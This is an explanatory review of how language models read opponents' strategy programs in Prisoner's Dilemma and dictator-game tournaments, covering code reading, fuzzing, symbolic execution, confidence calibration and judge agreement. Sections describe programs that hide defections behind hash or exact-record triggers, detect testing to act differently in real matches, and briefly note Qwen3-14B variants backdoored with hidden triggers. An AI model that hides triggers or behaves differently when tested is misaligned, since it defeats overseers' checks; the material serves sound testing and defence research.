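Against the first three programs, a player that reads its opponent's code perfectly gains only 1 to 3 points. It can gain much more only against the constant cooperator, by exploiting an opponent that would have cooperated anyway. A model that plays tit-for-tat can therefore score well in such a tournament without understanding its opponents, and a model that reads code well will barely stand out. In the experiments with Kimi-K2, the agents moved toward tit-for-tat, which made their scores an even weaker measure of how well they read code.

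Reading an opponent's code matters more in a single round than in repeated play, because there are no earlier moves to respond to. How much it helps depends on how many opponents are conditional cooperators, since a player that always defects misses out on mutual cooperation with them. The 2013 tournament used a single round, but many entries moved at random or always cooperated, so defecting against almost everyone was enough to do well.

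A player can also read its opponent correctly and still score badly. One entrant in 2013 deliberately had a program cooperate with constant cooperators, hoping to win the trust of programs that tested for this. Three constant cooperators entered, and the program missed the extra points it could have earned by defecting against them. Someone who looked only at its score might conclude that it had failed to recognize them. The look-ahead agent may have lost points in the Coin Game because it gave the coins to its simulation in the wrong order.

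Comparing the same model's results with and without the code, as Rahmani and colleagues did, controls for general playing strength. It doesn't show whether the model misread the code or read it correctly but failed to use what it learned. Testing that requires recording what the model expected before the match and comparing it with what the opponent did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents already recorded much of this, because the prompt told them to analyze the opponent's previous program before planning their own. Running those programs would show which analyses were correct and whether the agents that read more accurately also earned more points.

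## Combining reading with running and formal analysis

A player who has an opponent's source code can run the program as well as have a model read it. Running it shows definitively what it does, but only in the cases tried, while a model reading the code can consider every case but makes mistakes. Two testing methods extend running to more cases. *Fuzzing* runs a program on many generated inputs. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) explains that *symbolic execution* runs a program on symbols that stand for whole sets of inputs, and follows the different paths those inputs can take. A solver, software that finds values satisfying a list of conditions, then works out which inputs lead down a given path.

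No published study appears to have combined all of these methods on strategy programs, but several studies of ordinary software have measured what a language model adds to individual methods.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Normalize the code by deleting comments and replacing names in a copy that only the model reads. Any hidden branch remains. In a further sign that renaming costs strong models little, Sultan and colleagues found that it did not affect performance when models judged whether programs stop.
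2. Have the model list every condition that could lead to a defection, with a record of moves that would satisfy it. The list tells the later steps where to look. It can't show that the program is safe, because the model may have overlooked a condition.
3. Run the original program for the full length of the match against chosen opponents, including a constant cooperator, a constant defector, opponents that produce the records from step 2, and the player's own program. If neither program uses random numbers or outside information, the last of these runs shows exactly what will happen in the real match. It shows nothing about a match in which either program has changed. Choosing good opponents takes skill, and in RevengeBench Rahmani and colleagues found that probing with custom opponents helped mainly the stronger models.
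4. Fuzz the remaining records by playing random moves. Any defection that turns up is real. If none does, a trigger that many records satisfy becomes unlikely, but a rare one remains possible.
5. Use symbolic execution to look for a record that leads to a defecting path. If the solver finds one, the player can replay it to confirm the defection. If the solver proves that no such record exists, the path never runs, provided the tool has represented the code correctly. If the solver gives up, the question remains open.
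6. Give the model the results and ask it to judge the conditions that remain open. This judgment is as fallible as any other reading, so it should never overrule a defection that a run has shown.

Steps 4 and 5 need a precise question, such as whether the program ever defects against an opponent that has always cooperated. Defection alone is not suspicious, because tit-for-tat also defects after its opponent does. Testing tools often measure how many lines of code the tests have run, which can mislead here. In the earlier program with the missing comma, the same line returns D after a provocation and in rounds 9 and 10, so a few short matches can run every line without revealing the two unprovoked defections.

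### A defection after one exact record

The following program defects only in round 11, and only if its opponent's first ten moves match the string exactly.

```
def secret_record(my_history, opp_history):
    if opp_history == list("CCDCCCDCCD"):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Ten moves can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different records, so an opponent that moves at random sets off the trigger with probability 1/1,024 per match. The chance that n random matches all miss it is (1,023/1,024)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3,070 matches for a 95% chance of seeing the defection.

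Trying each record once takes only 1,024 matches and is certain to succeed, so a tester should not choose records this short at random. But with a fifty-move trigger there are about 10¹⁵ records, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

Symbolic execution treats the ten moves as unknowns, m₁ to m₁₀. The comparison splits the program into two paths, and the path that returns D requires m₁ = C, m₂ = C, m₃ = D and so on. Each condition fixes one move, so the solver finds the trigger immediately and would take little longer if it were fifty moves long.

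This trigger is harmless to a player who never defects first, because it requires defections that such a player would not make. An author who wanted to exploit that player would use ten cooperations as the trigger instead. Random matches are no more likely to produce ten cooperations than to produce the original trigger, but the constant cooperator in step 3 produces them in the first match.

### A defection against one exact program

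The next program receives its opponent's source code and ignores the moves.

```
from hashlib import sha256

def secret_opponent(my_history, opp_history, opp_source):
    if sha256(opp_source.encode()).hexdigest() == TARGET:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

`TARGET` stands for a fixed string of 64 characters. SHA-256 is a one-way hash function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text with a given fingerprint. Random histories never set off this trigger because the condition doesn't depend on them. Trying random source texts doesn't help either, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints.

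The solver also fails. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, wrote small C programs that each hide a trigger behind one known difficulty. In one program, the trigger is an input whose hash matches a fixed value. The hash comes from SHA-1, an older hash function that scrambles its input in 80 rounds. All three tools tested, KLEE, Triton and Angr, failed on both programs of this kind.

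Without inverting the hash, a reader can see that the program compares its opponent's code with a stored hash and defects on a match, and can refuse to trust the program for that reason. For longer programs, the tester can replace the comparison with an unknown that may be true or false, then use a solver to find which moves depend on it.

However, a reader that distrusts every program that uses a hash would wrongly suspect some cooperative ones. For example, a version of Tennenholtz's exact-copy program could compare hashes of the two source codes and cooperate when they match. The reader therefore has to check which move a match leads to.

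The player can also run the program with their own final source code as `opp_source`. If the stored fingerprint belongs to that code, the program defects in the test. Adding a blank line to the code would then change its fingerprint and stop it from triggering the defection. The program's author can prevent this by hashing something that small edits don't change, such as the moves the player's code makes against a fixed opponent.

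### Measured gains from combining methods

*Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) tests a tool called Gordian on 53 programs with hidden triggers, from the collection that Xu and colleagues started. Gordian uses KLEE for most of the analysis and asks a language model for help only with code that KLEE's solver handles badly. If a condition depends on the sine of x, for example, the model can write a function that works backward from the sine to x, while the solver handles the other conditions. Gordian replays every input it finds on the original program, so a mistake by the model can waste time or leave a trigger undiscovered, but it can't produce a false detection.

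*ConcoLixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) presents a tool for concolic testing of Python programs. The tool runs a program on an ordinary input, records the branch conditions it encounters, and uses a solver to find a new input that reverses one of them. GPT-4o-mini suggests inputs at the start, and again when the solver fails or the tests stop reaching new code.

The first row gives the share of hidden triggers each method set off, and the other rows give the share of lines it ran. Ranges cover different solvers or models.

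| Programs | Solver alone | Model without solver | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 C programs with hidden triggers | 32–40% | 62–66% | 85–94% |
| A mathematical library in C | 57–70% | 29–31% | 83–90% |
| 22 Python functions from real projects | 57.0% | 61.9% | 72.2% |
| 75 functions from two Python libraries | 61.7% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| 22 Python functions written for the test | 84.6% | 81.7% | 93.2% |

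The third column uses a different baseline for each language. For the C programs, it is ConcoLLMic, a separate tool in which a model does the solver's work. For the Python functions, it is only GPT-4o-mini's first set of suggested inputs, so a model that could see the results and try again might do better.

The stronger method depends on the code. ConcoLLMic beat KLEE on the hidden triggers but ran less than half as much of the mathematical library as KLEE did with its best solver. On the 75 library functions, the model's inputs alone did almost as well as the full combination.

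The comparison between KLEE and Gordian best isolates what a model adds, because Bouras and Mechtaev used the same solver settings with and without the model's code. In a sample of 100 attempts to write a backward function, the model succeeded in only 45. Another 37 produced defective code, and 18 never led to a usable input. That success rate was still good enough to be useful because each result was checked by running it. Gordian's best run missed 3 of the 53 triggers.

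A model's suggestions can also make testing worse. On three of the functions written for the test, the solver alone ran every line, while the combined tool ran only 77% to 88%. Chen, Hong and Yu explain that the suggested inputs changed the order of the search and used up part of a fixed budget. The three functions apply simple rules to numbers and categories, as many strategy programs do. It therefore makes sense to try the solver first for conditions on the record of moves.

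The model helped most where the code passes its input to a library. In one function that searches text for phone numbers and dates, the solver alone reached 31.6% of the lines, and adding the model's inputs raised this to 100%. Python tools often cannot track an unknown value after a library function processes it. A program's author could therefore hide a simple trigger from the solver by joining the moves into a string and testing it with a library's pattern search.

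Studies of fuzzing suggest that much of the gain comes from showing the model what happened in earlier runs. *PILOT* (2025) uses a model to write test inputs for command-line programs. It reports that branch coverage, a measure of how many outcomes of conditions the tests exercise, fell by 27.5% when the model wrote its inputs only once without seeing the results. Coverage fell by 27.9% when the prompt omitted the path to the target code. *EchoFuzz* (2026), which tests smart contracts, found that feedback from runs let the model keep reaching new code after other fuzzers had stalled.

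How a system organizes its search can matter more than any single use of the model. In *ELFuzz* (2025), a model writes and revises programs that generate inputs. Removing the structure that guides the search lowered coverage by up to 62.5%, while removing one kind of revision lowered it by at most 26.2%, and by almost nothing on four of the programs tested.

A model can also write a claim about a program as a logical formula for a solver to check. Sultan and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check Claude Sonnet 4.5's formulas for the inputs that make a program run forever. The model's first formula was correct 87% of the time on the short programs mentioned earlier and 77% on 40 others whose conditions involve products or squares. Most of its wrong formulas for the harder programs left out an earlier condition or covered only some of the inputs. A player could ask a model for a formula describing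 when an opponent program defects and have a solver compare it with the code. If the formula left out some defections, the solver could return one of the records the formula should have covered.

None of these studies measures false trust or false suspicion. Reaching more code should reduce false trust, but the percentages in the table don't show by how much.

### Programs that detect testing

A program that can distinguish a test from a real match can cooperate in one and defect in the other. Two of Xu and colleagues' example triggers depend on the computer running the program. One activates only if the operating system has assigned the program process number 4096, and the other only if the program's input is the name of an existing file. KLEE, Triton and Angr found none of the 11 triggers in the two groups these examples come from. These tools solve only for values that someone has marked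 as unknown, and the process number wasn't marked.

A strategy program could check the clock or the computer's name in the same way. A Prisoner's Dilemma strategy has no obvious reason to look at either, so a reader doesn't need to know which value triggers the defection. Step 6 can reject such a program even if steps 3 to 5 find nothing.

A program can also detect a test from the record of moves. If a tester makes up records instead of playing whole matches, `my_history` may contain moves that the program would never have made. The program can recompute its own moves, detect the mismatch and cooperate. Testers can avoid this by playing every match from the first round.

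An opponent that receives the other program's source code could also cooperate only with the well-known strategies that testers use. Testing it against the player's own program exposes this, as long as the test gives the opponent exactly the text it will receive in the match.

### Randomness, time limits and too many paths

If a program chooses its moves at random, its behavior in a test run may differ from its behavior in the match. If it defects with probability 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a defection. Even after 300 runs without one, defection rates of up to about 1% remain plausible.

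Knowing the exact probability that an opponent will cooperate doesn't always help either. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot that acts for Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, it keeps her money. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that the robot will cooperate, but not what it will do.

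1. Lending pays on average if 20p is greater than 100(1 − p), which means that p must exceed 5/6, or about 83%.
2. Bob knows this, so he has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more often than that.
3. At 83%, Alice gains nothing on average from lending and can't recover the $2,000.
4. She therefore doesn't pay for the test, and in the only equilibrium she doesn't lend.

The result changes if Alice can predict the robot's actual move, in which case both can gain. It also changes if she can offer a safer but less profitable loan. Bob's robot then has to cooperate about 88% of the time to get the full loan, which leaves Alice enough profit to pay for a cheap test.

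Running a test for longer doesn't always help. When Xu and colleagues raised the time limit from 60 to 300 seconds, Angr solved 21 of their 62 programs instead of 16, but raising it to 1,800 seconds added none. A program's author can put a long calculation before the decision to defect, and a tester who runs out of time during the calculation learns nothing about the code after it.

Another obstacle is the number of paths, which may double with every condition that can go either way. A loop that checks 200 moves one at a time could create up to 2²⁰⁰ paths. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) describes the usual response, which is to choose paths by rules of thumb, such as preferring those that reach new code. This can find a defection sooner, but it leaves some paths unexplored, so the search no longer proves that the program never defects.

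### Opponents that respond to the player's program

A test against an opponent that reads source code is valid only for the two programs tested. For example, a player might see the opponent cooperate in a test and try to exploit it by submitting a program that always defects. If the opponent cooperates conditionally, it will read the new program and defect. Each edit therefore requires another test, and if both players keep revising, neither can test the final pair. The submitted programs could run the tests themselves during the match, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish.

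Kovařík and colleagues prove that spending resources to learn only an opponent's action probabilities never helps in a game where the opponent sees the player's action before choosing its own. The theorem doesn't cover program games directly, because the opponent sees the player's action rather than its source code. But it suggests that testing is least useful against an opponent that can adapt to the tester.

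### The case for a restricted language

Many of these problems come from what a program is allowed to access. Organizers can remove them by using a parser to reject any program that contains instructions outside an approved list. A program without access to the clock, files or process number can't use them to detect a test. Putting a fixed limit on every loop also ensures that every run ends.

A much stricter rule would accept only finite-state machines. Such a program is a list of states, each with a move, a next state if the opponent cooperates, and a next state if the opponent defects. Tit-for-tat needs two states. To check whether a machine with k states ever defects first, a tester starts at its first state and follows the transitions for cooperation, looking for a state whose move is to defect. The machine returns to a state it has already visited within k steps, so checking k steps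 is enough for a match of any length.

Hidden countdowns also become visible, because counting rounds takes states. A machine that cooperates with a constant cooperator for nine rounds and defects in the tenth needs at least ten states. With fewer, it would return to an earlier state by round 10 and cooperate forever. A limit of nine states would therefore rule out this defection.

These machines receive only their opponents' moves, however, so they can't use an opponent's code to cooperate in a single round. A compromise is to let a program run its opponent without reading the text, as the 2014 tournament did. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that programs that work by running their opponents respond identically to any two opponents that behave the same way. A rule allowing only such programs would exclude the hash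 trigger, and renaming a variable would no longer break cooperation.

This compromise also has drawbacks. Programs that run each other need some randomness to avoid running forever, which makes them harder to test. Cooper and colleagues also prove that such programs can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can unless they share a source of random numbers. The rule would also exclude honest programs that search for proofs about their opponent's code, such as DupocBot.

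No published experiment appears to compare how well models read programs in restricted and unrestricted languages. The main reason to restrict the language is therefore that it makes mechanical checks complete, so that less depends on the model's reading.

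## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

When neither running a program nor formally analyzing it settles whether a condition holds, the player has to rely on the model's judgment. To choose a move, the player needs to know how likely that judgment is to be right. A model can state its confidence as a number, such as 90%, but the number is useful only if about 90% of the answers given with that confidence are correct. This match between stated confidence and accuracy is called *calibration*. No published study appears to have measured calibration on opponent programs, so the evidence comes from ordinary code.

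### How confident a player needs to be

Suppose that in a single round there is a probability p that the opponent cooperates exactly when the player does, and that otherwise it always defects. With the usual payoffs, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1 in either case, so cooperating is better when p exceeds 1/3. If a player who cooperates with a defector loses 10 points instead of earning 0, cooperating earns 3p − 10(1 − p) on average, and p must exceed 11/13, or about 85%.

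Overconfidence may do no harm in the first game but a lot in the second. If a reader gives programs a 90% chance of being conditional cooperators when only half of them are, a player who trusts the reader will cooperate. In the first game, that player averages 1.5 points, which is still more than the 1 point it would get by not cooperating. In the second, it loses 3.5 points on average instead of gaining 1.

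The player also needs the model's confidence to be an estimate of p, the probability that the opponent will cooperate if the player does and defect otherwise. SPARC's question has the same answer for such an opponent and for one that always cooperates, so confidence in that answer doesn't give the player p. Against a constant cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns only 3. If the opponent is a constant cooperator with probability q, cooperating earns 3p + 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q, so cooperating is better only when p exceeds (1 + q)/3. With q at 20%, that threshold is 40%.

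### Measuring calibration

Researchers cannot check exact calibration with a limited number of answers, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) notes, so they use summary measures. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers by confidence, usually into ten bins, and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better on both measures.

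In this invented example, three readers each judge ten programs and get seven right.

| Reader's confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five programs (all right), 60% on the other five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.145 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% on all ten | 0.25 | 0.273 |

The first reader's gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so its ECE is their average, 0.15. Its Brier score is (5 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36)/10 = 0.145. The second reader has a perfect ECE, but only the first reader's confidence can help a player decide which programs to trust. Of the two measures, only the Brier score reflects this difference.

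If a model gets a fraction *a* of its answers right, reporting *a* as its confidence in every answer gives a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) uses this score as its baseline. A model with a worse score would improve it by reporting its average accuracy every time.

### Ways to obtain a number

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. Another is to use the probabilities the model assigns to each token as it writes. A third is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

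Spiess and colleagues tested the first two methods on code written by GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now old models. Neither method worked reliably, and ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time. Token probabilities measure how likely the text is, not whether the program works. *Code-MUE* (2026) points out that a model can be confident about the next keyword but uncertain about the program's overall logic.

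Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, found a similar problem in newer models. They had three models write code for 100 security-sensitive tasks and then estimate whether it was secure. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini. When confidence was measured from token probabilities, ECE was about 0.80 for both models for which those probabilities were available.

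Part of this overconfidence comes from the scoring. The researchers told each model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but they counted code that failed those tests as insecure. The models also estimated whether the code worked at all. This mismatch didn't affect those estimates, but their ECE was even higher and ranged from 0.42 to 0.78.

Confidence can be estimated from how often a model's samples agree, without access to token probabilities. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2024) studies ways to turn this agreement into a confidence score. For example, a player could ask for ten predictions of an opponent's move in round 10 and treat eight answers of C as 80% confidence. But if the model miscounts the record in the same way every time, all ten answers will agree and be wrong. Siddiq and colleagues use the name "sampling-based consistency" for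 a different measure, the share of samples that pass the tests. They report an ECE near zero, but this isn't evidence for counting agreement because their measure already uses the correct answers.

Combining signals can help a player rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines token probabilities, agreement between outlines of the algorithm, and agreement between the sampled programs' behavior when run. Across five models, this raised the average chance that a correct program ranks above an incorrect one from about 70% to 78%. A score that ranks programs well can still be far too high for all of them, so a player would have to rescale it before comparing it with a threshold such as 85%.

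Platt scaling, the usual method for correcting a model's confidence, fits a curve from reported confidence to observed accuracy. In Spiess and colleagues' study, it cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of that improvement didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, because the curve often moved the confidence in every answer close to the model's average accuracy. Fitting the curve could also require more than 64 answers already marked right or wrong. A curve fitted to line completions made confidence much worse when the researchers applied it to whole functions. A curve fitted to programs in the Axelrod library could likewise make confidence worse on programs from hostile opponents.

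*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether it can solve the problem, from its confidence afterward, which concerns whether its particular answer is right. A player could use the first to decide whether to run more tests and the second to choose a move.

### Confidence in predicted outputs

The study closest to predicting an opponent's move is *Open the Oyster* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked six models to predict what short programs do and to give a percentage confidence in each answer. They then told each model to imagine that its answer was wrong and to state its confidence again. The table gives Brier scores for four of the models on CRUXEval's output task. The last column gives each model's baseline, calculated from the published results after Platt scaling.

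| Model | First confidence | After imagining an error | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.257 | 0.194 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.317 | 0.260 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.477 | 0.352 | 0.25 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, has by far the best score, mainly because it got about 98% of the answers right. Its confidence is only slightly more informative than reporting 98% every time. The other three models' initial confidence scores worse than a baseline that always reports the model's own accuracy. Asking them to imagine an error improved all three scores, but only DeepSeek-V3 then beat its baseline.

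DeepSeek-R1 did less well on two questions that matter when a player wants to know whether an opponent's hidden branch, such as one containing `return "D"`, ever runs. It was right about 97% of the time about whether a given line runs, but its Brier score of 0.032 was no better than if it had given every answer the same confidence. Its confidence gave little indication of which answers were wrong. It was right about 73% of the time about which line runs next, and its score of 0.232 was worse than the 0.20 that a constant confidence would have given.

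Good calibration on one set of programs is weak evidence of good calibration on another. Qwen3-32B scored 0.317 on CRUXEval's outputs but 0.046 on outputs from REval, a different benchmark.

Reasoning models also tend to be better calibrated outside code. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found this on knowledge and reasoning questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that more reasoning generally improved calibration. However, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

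### What misleading comments do to confidence

False comments and hints make many models less accurate, and a calibrated model's confidence would fall by as much as its accuracy. Lam and colleagues report that reasoning models become less confident when they recheck their work on code with misleading text. Whether this improves calibration depends on how much accuracy the model loses. DeepSeek-R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate under false hints, so a large fall in confidence would have made it underconfident. o3-mini at high effort lost about 28 points of accuracy, so its confidence would have had to fall by about as much for it to stay calibrated.

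Comments can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether statements about a function's result were correct. With vague comments, they rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5, versus 3.99 without comments, but they were no more accurate. Their confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy. These comments were incomplete rather than false, and language models may respond differently. A player could test for this by asking a model for its confidence with and without a program's comments.

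### How common cooperative programs are

Even a reader with known error rates can't give the right confidence without knowing how common cooperative programs are. Suppose that it correctly identifies 88% of conditional cooperators and 88% of defectors. (The best model on SPARC had about this accuracy overall, but the benchmark doesn't report the two rates separately.)

Suppose a model correctly classifies 88% of conditional cooperators and 88% of defectors. If 500 of 1,000 programs are conditional cooperators and the rest are defectors, the model labels 440 cooperators and 60 defectors as cooperators, so 88% of those labels are correct. If only 100 are conditional cooperators, it labels 88 of them and 108 of the 900 defectors as cooperators, so only 45% of those labels (88 of 196) are correct.

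| Conditional cooperators among all programs | Among programs the reader clears | Among programs the reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 55% |

A 45% chance that a cleared program will cooperate is enough to justify cooperating with it in the ordinary game, where the threshold is 1/3, but not when a player loses 10 points by being exploited. In the bottom row, a program the reader rejects is still more likely than not to cooperate, so a player in the ordinary game should cooperate with it anyway.

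With these error rates, the reader's verdict should affect the player's move in the ordinary game only if between 6% and 79% of programs are conditional cooperators. The player should always defect below that range and always cooperate above it. If the player loses 10 points when exploited, the range is 43% to 98%. These figures hold only if the error rates stay fixed, which they won't if opponents search for programs that the reader misjudges.

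### From a belief to a move

A model may also fail to act on what it has worked out about its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, sentence by sentence as it reasons about its opponent and chooses a move. The model played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. It saw up to ten recent rounds but not its opponent's code, and the prompt gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round.

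The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about its own next move. They inferred the model's belief and planned move from the probabilities it gave to the options. The table compares the results before any reasoning with the results at the end of it.

| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
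|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Constant defector | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random player | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The belief usually settled before the planned move. At the median, the belief reached its final value 29% of the way through the reasoning against a constant defector and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The planned move settled at about 98% against every opponent. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the planned move better than the reverse. This is consistent with beliefs guiding moves, although the order alone doesn't prove it.

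A correct belief mattered most against tit-for-tat, where the best move is to cooperate. The model tended to defect when it was uncertain, which happened to be right against the random player even though it rarely identified that strategy. Against tit-for-tat, it often defected and then misidentified the opponent as a constant defector when it retaliated. After a round of mutual defection with tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation for good would earn an average of 7 points over the rest of the game, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect.

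Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model expressed less confusion as a game went on, whether or not its belief was correct, and rarely reconsidered a wrong belief once it had settled on one. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong belief, it had held the right one earlier in its reasoning. Some of these errors were hard to avoid, because different strategies can produce the same ten rounds.

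Source code is more direct evidence than a record of moves, so a model that reads it may make this mistake less often. The model could still reach a correct reading and then abandon it, and its final confidence might not show this. A player could ask the model for the probability of each type of opponent at several points in its reasoning, and run further tests if the answer changes sharply. The player could also calculate the move from those probabilities and the payoffs instead of leaving that to the model.

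## Opponents described by a prompt or written policy

When the opponent is a language model, the other player may be able to read only its prompt or a policy written in ordinary language. Such a text is easier to read than code, but it doesn't determine what the model will do.

### What the text leaves open

Suppose an opponent's prompt is "Copy the other player's last move, but defect in round 10." This is the same strategy as the earlier program that defects in round 10. Python runs that program the same way every time, but a model with this prompt may miscount the rounds, or reason that defecting is unkind and cooperate to the end. Another model may follow the same prompt exactly. Even a single model can choose differently on two runs, because it generates its words partly at random.

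Context also affects whether a model cooperates or defects. *Framing the Game* (2025) asked models to choose between the two in short invented situations. A simple classifier predicted their answers reasonably well from the topic, the actors, the kind of world and the order in which the two options appeared.

A model can also respond to a condition that isn't written in its prompt. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes versions of the model Qwen3-14B that were trained further to behave unusually only after a trigger. One replies entirely in French when the prompt contains a certain marker. The condition is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so reading the prompt can't reveal it.

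Players can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the model write a complete strategy as a program before play. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) uses this approach for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and points out that users can then inspect and test a strategy, and reject it if it doesn't do what they asked.

### Nine written strategies and one judge

The strategies in Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game are written in prose. In each round, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. The recipient has no move. Claude Opus 4.6, the judge, reads both players' strategies and applies the dictator's. The nine strategies total about 500 words. Each played dictator against all nine, including a copy of itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

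| Strategy | When it shares | Shared with | Received from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient reciprocates | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
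| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's decision depends on its opponent in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

A player who receives v units scores ln(1 + v), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Taking everything gives the dictator ln 61, or about 4.11, and sharing gives each player ln 31, or about 3.43.

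1. Sharing costs the dictator ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68.
2. Being shared with gains the recipient ln 31, or about 3.43, because otherwise it gets nothing.
3. The ratio of the two is about 5.07.

A strategy therefore still gains by sharing with five more opponents if this persuades one more to share with it. For the same reason, a strategy loses more by being misread than by misreading others. A cooperative recipient loses 3.43 if the judge wrongly classifies it as selfish, while a dictator loses only 0.68 if the judge wrongly makes it share with a selfish recipient. A dictator that wrongly takes gains 0.68, because the recipient has no later round in which to retaliate. Authors in this game therefore have more to gain from describing their own cooperation clearly than from testing others precisely.

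The ratio depends on the payoffs. If each unit were worth the same, a dictator who shared would lose exactly what the recipient gained, and the ratio would be 1.

### Where the judges disagreed

Glass had two other models judge the same 81 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. A judge that always answered "share" would have agreed with Opus on 55, so most of this agreement reflects similar readings of the texts. Fable's safety filters refused eight rounds involving Chivalry, so Claude Opus 4.8 judged those.

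All five disputed decisions concern how to classify a conditional strategy:

- The judges disagreed on whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocity. It shares with opponents whose decisions depend on the other player, which isn't quite the same thing.
- They disagreed on whether Anti-exploiter and Universalizability are too generous to defectors, in which case the coalition should punish them.
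- They also disagreed on how Chivalry and the conditional cooperator should treat each other.

A single disagreement can change the ranking. Opus classified Chivalry as taking from the conditional cooperator. The opposite classification would have given the conditional cooperator 3.43 more points and moved it from fourth place to first.

### How the judge settles mutual conditions

When two copies of Mirror play each other, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule. Programs that predict each other have the same problem. DupocBot settles the outcome by searching for proofs, but Mirror's text contains no such procedure, so the judge has to choose between sharing and taking.

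Glass includes Opus's reasoning for Mirror as dictator against Universalizability. To predict whether Universalizability would share, Opus had to work out whether copies of Mirror would share with each other. It compared them to tit-for-tat, called the strategy "cooperative in nature" and concluded that they would, so it decided that Mirror should share.

Glass accepts that logic doesn't force this answer, but defends it on the grounds that someone who writes a reciprocal strategy probably has tit-for-tat in mind, which never defects first. He describes the tendency to choose sharing as a disposition of the arena, meaning that it belongs to the judge and not to the strategies. With a more suspicious judge, the same two texts could lead to mutual taking.

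### Why agreement is not accuracy

In this game, the judge's reading of a text determines the move. If Opus judges that Mirror shares, that is Mirror's move, and there is no separate behavior to check the judgment against. The agreement of 79 out of 81 therefore measures how consistently models interpret the texts. It can't be compared with a score on SPARC, where running the program gives the correct answer.

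The published decisions allow some consistency checks. Mirror should treat each strategy as that strategy treats Mirror, and Chivalry should treat each strategy as that strategy treats Generous. Opus judged every pair separately, and its decisions satisfy both rules in all 18 cases.

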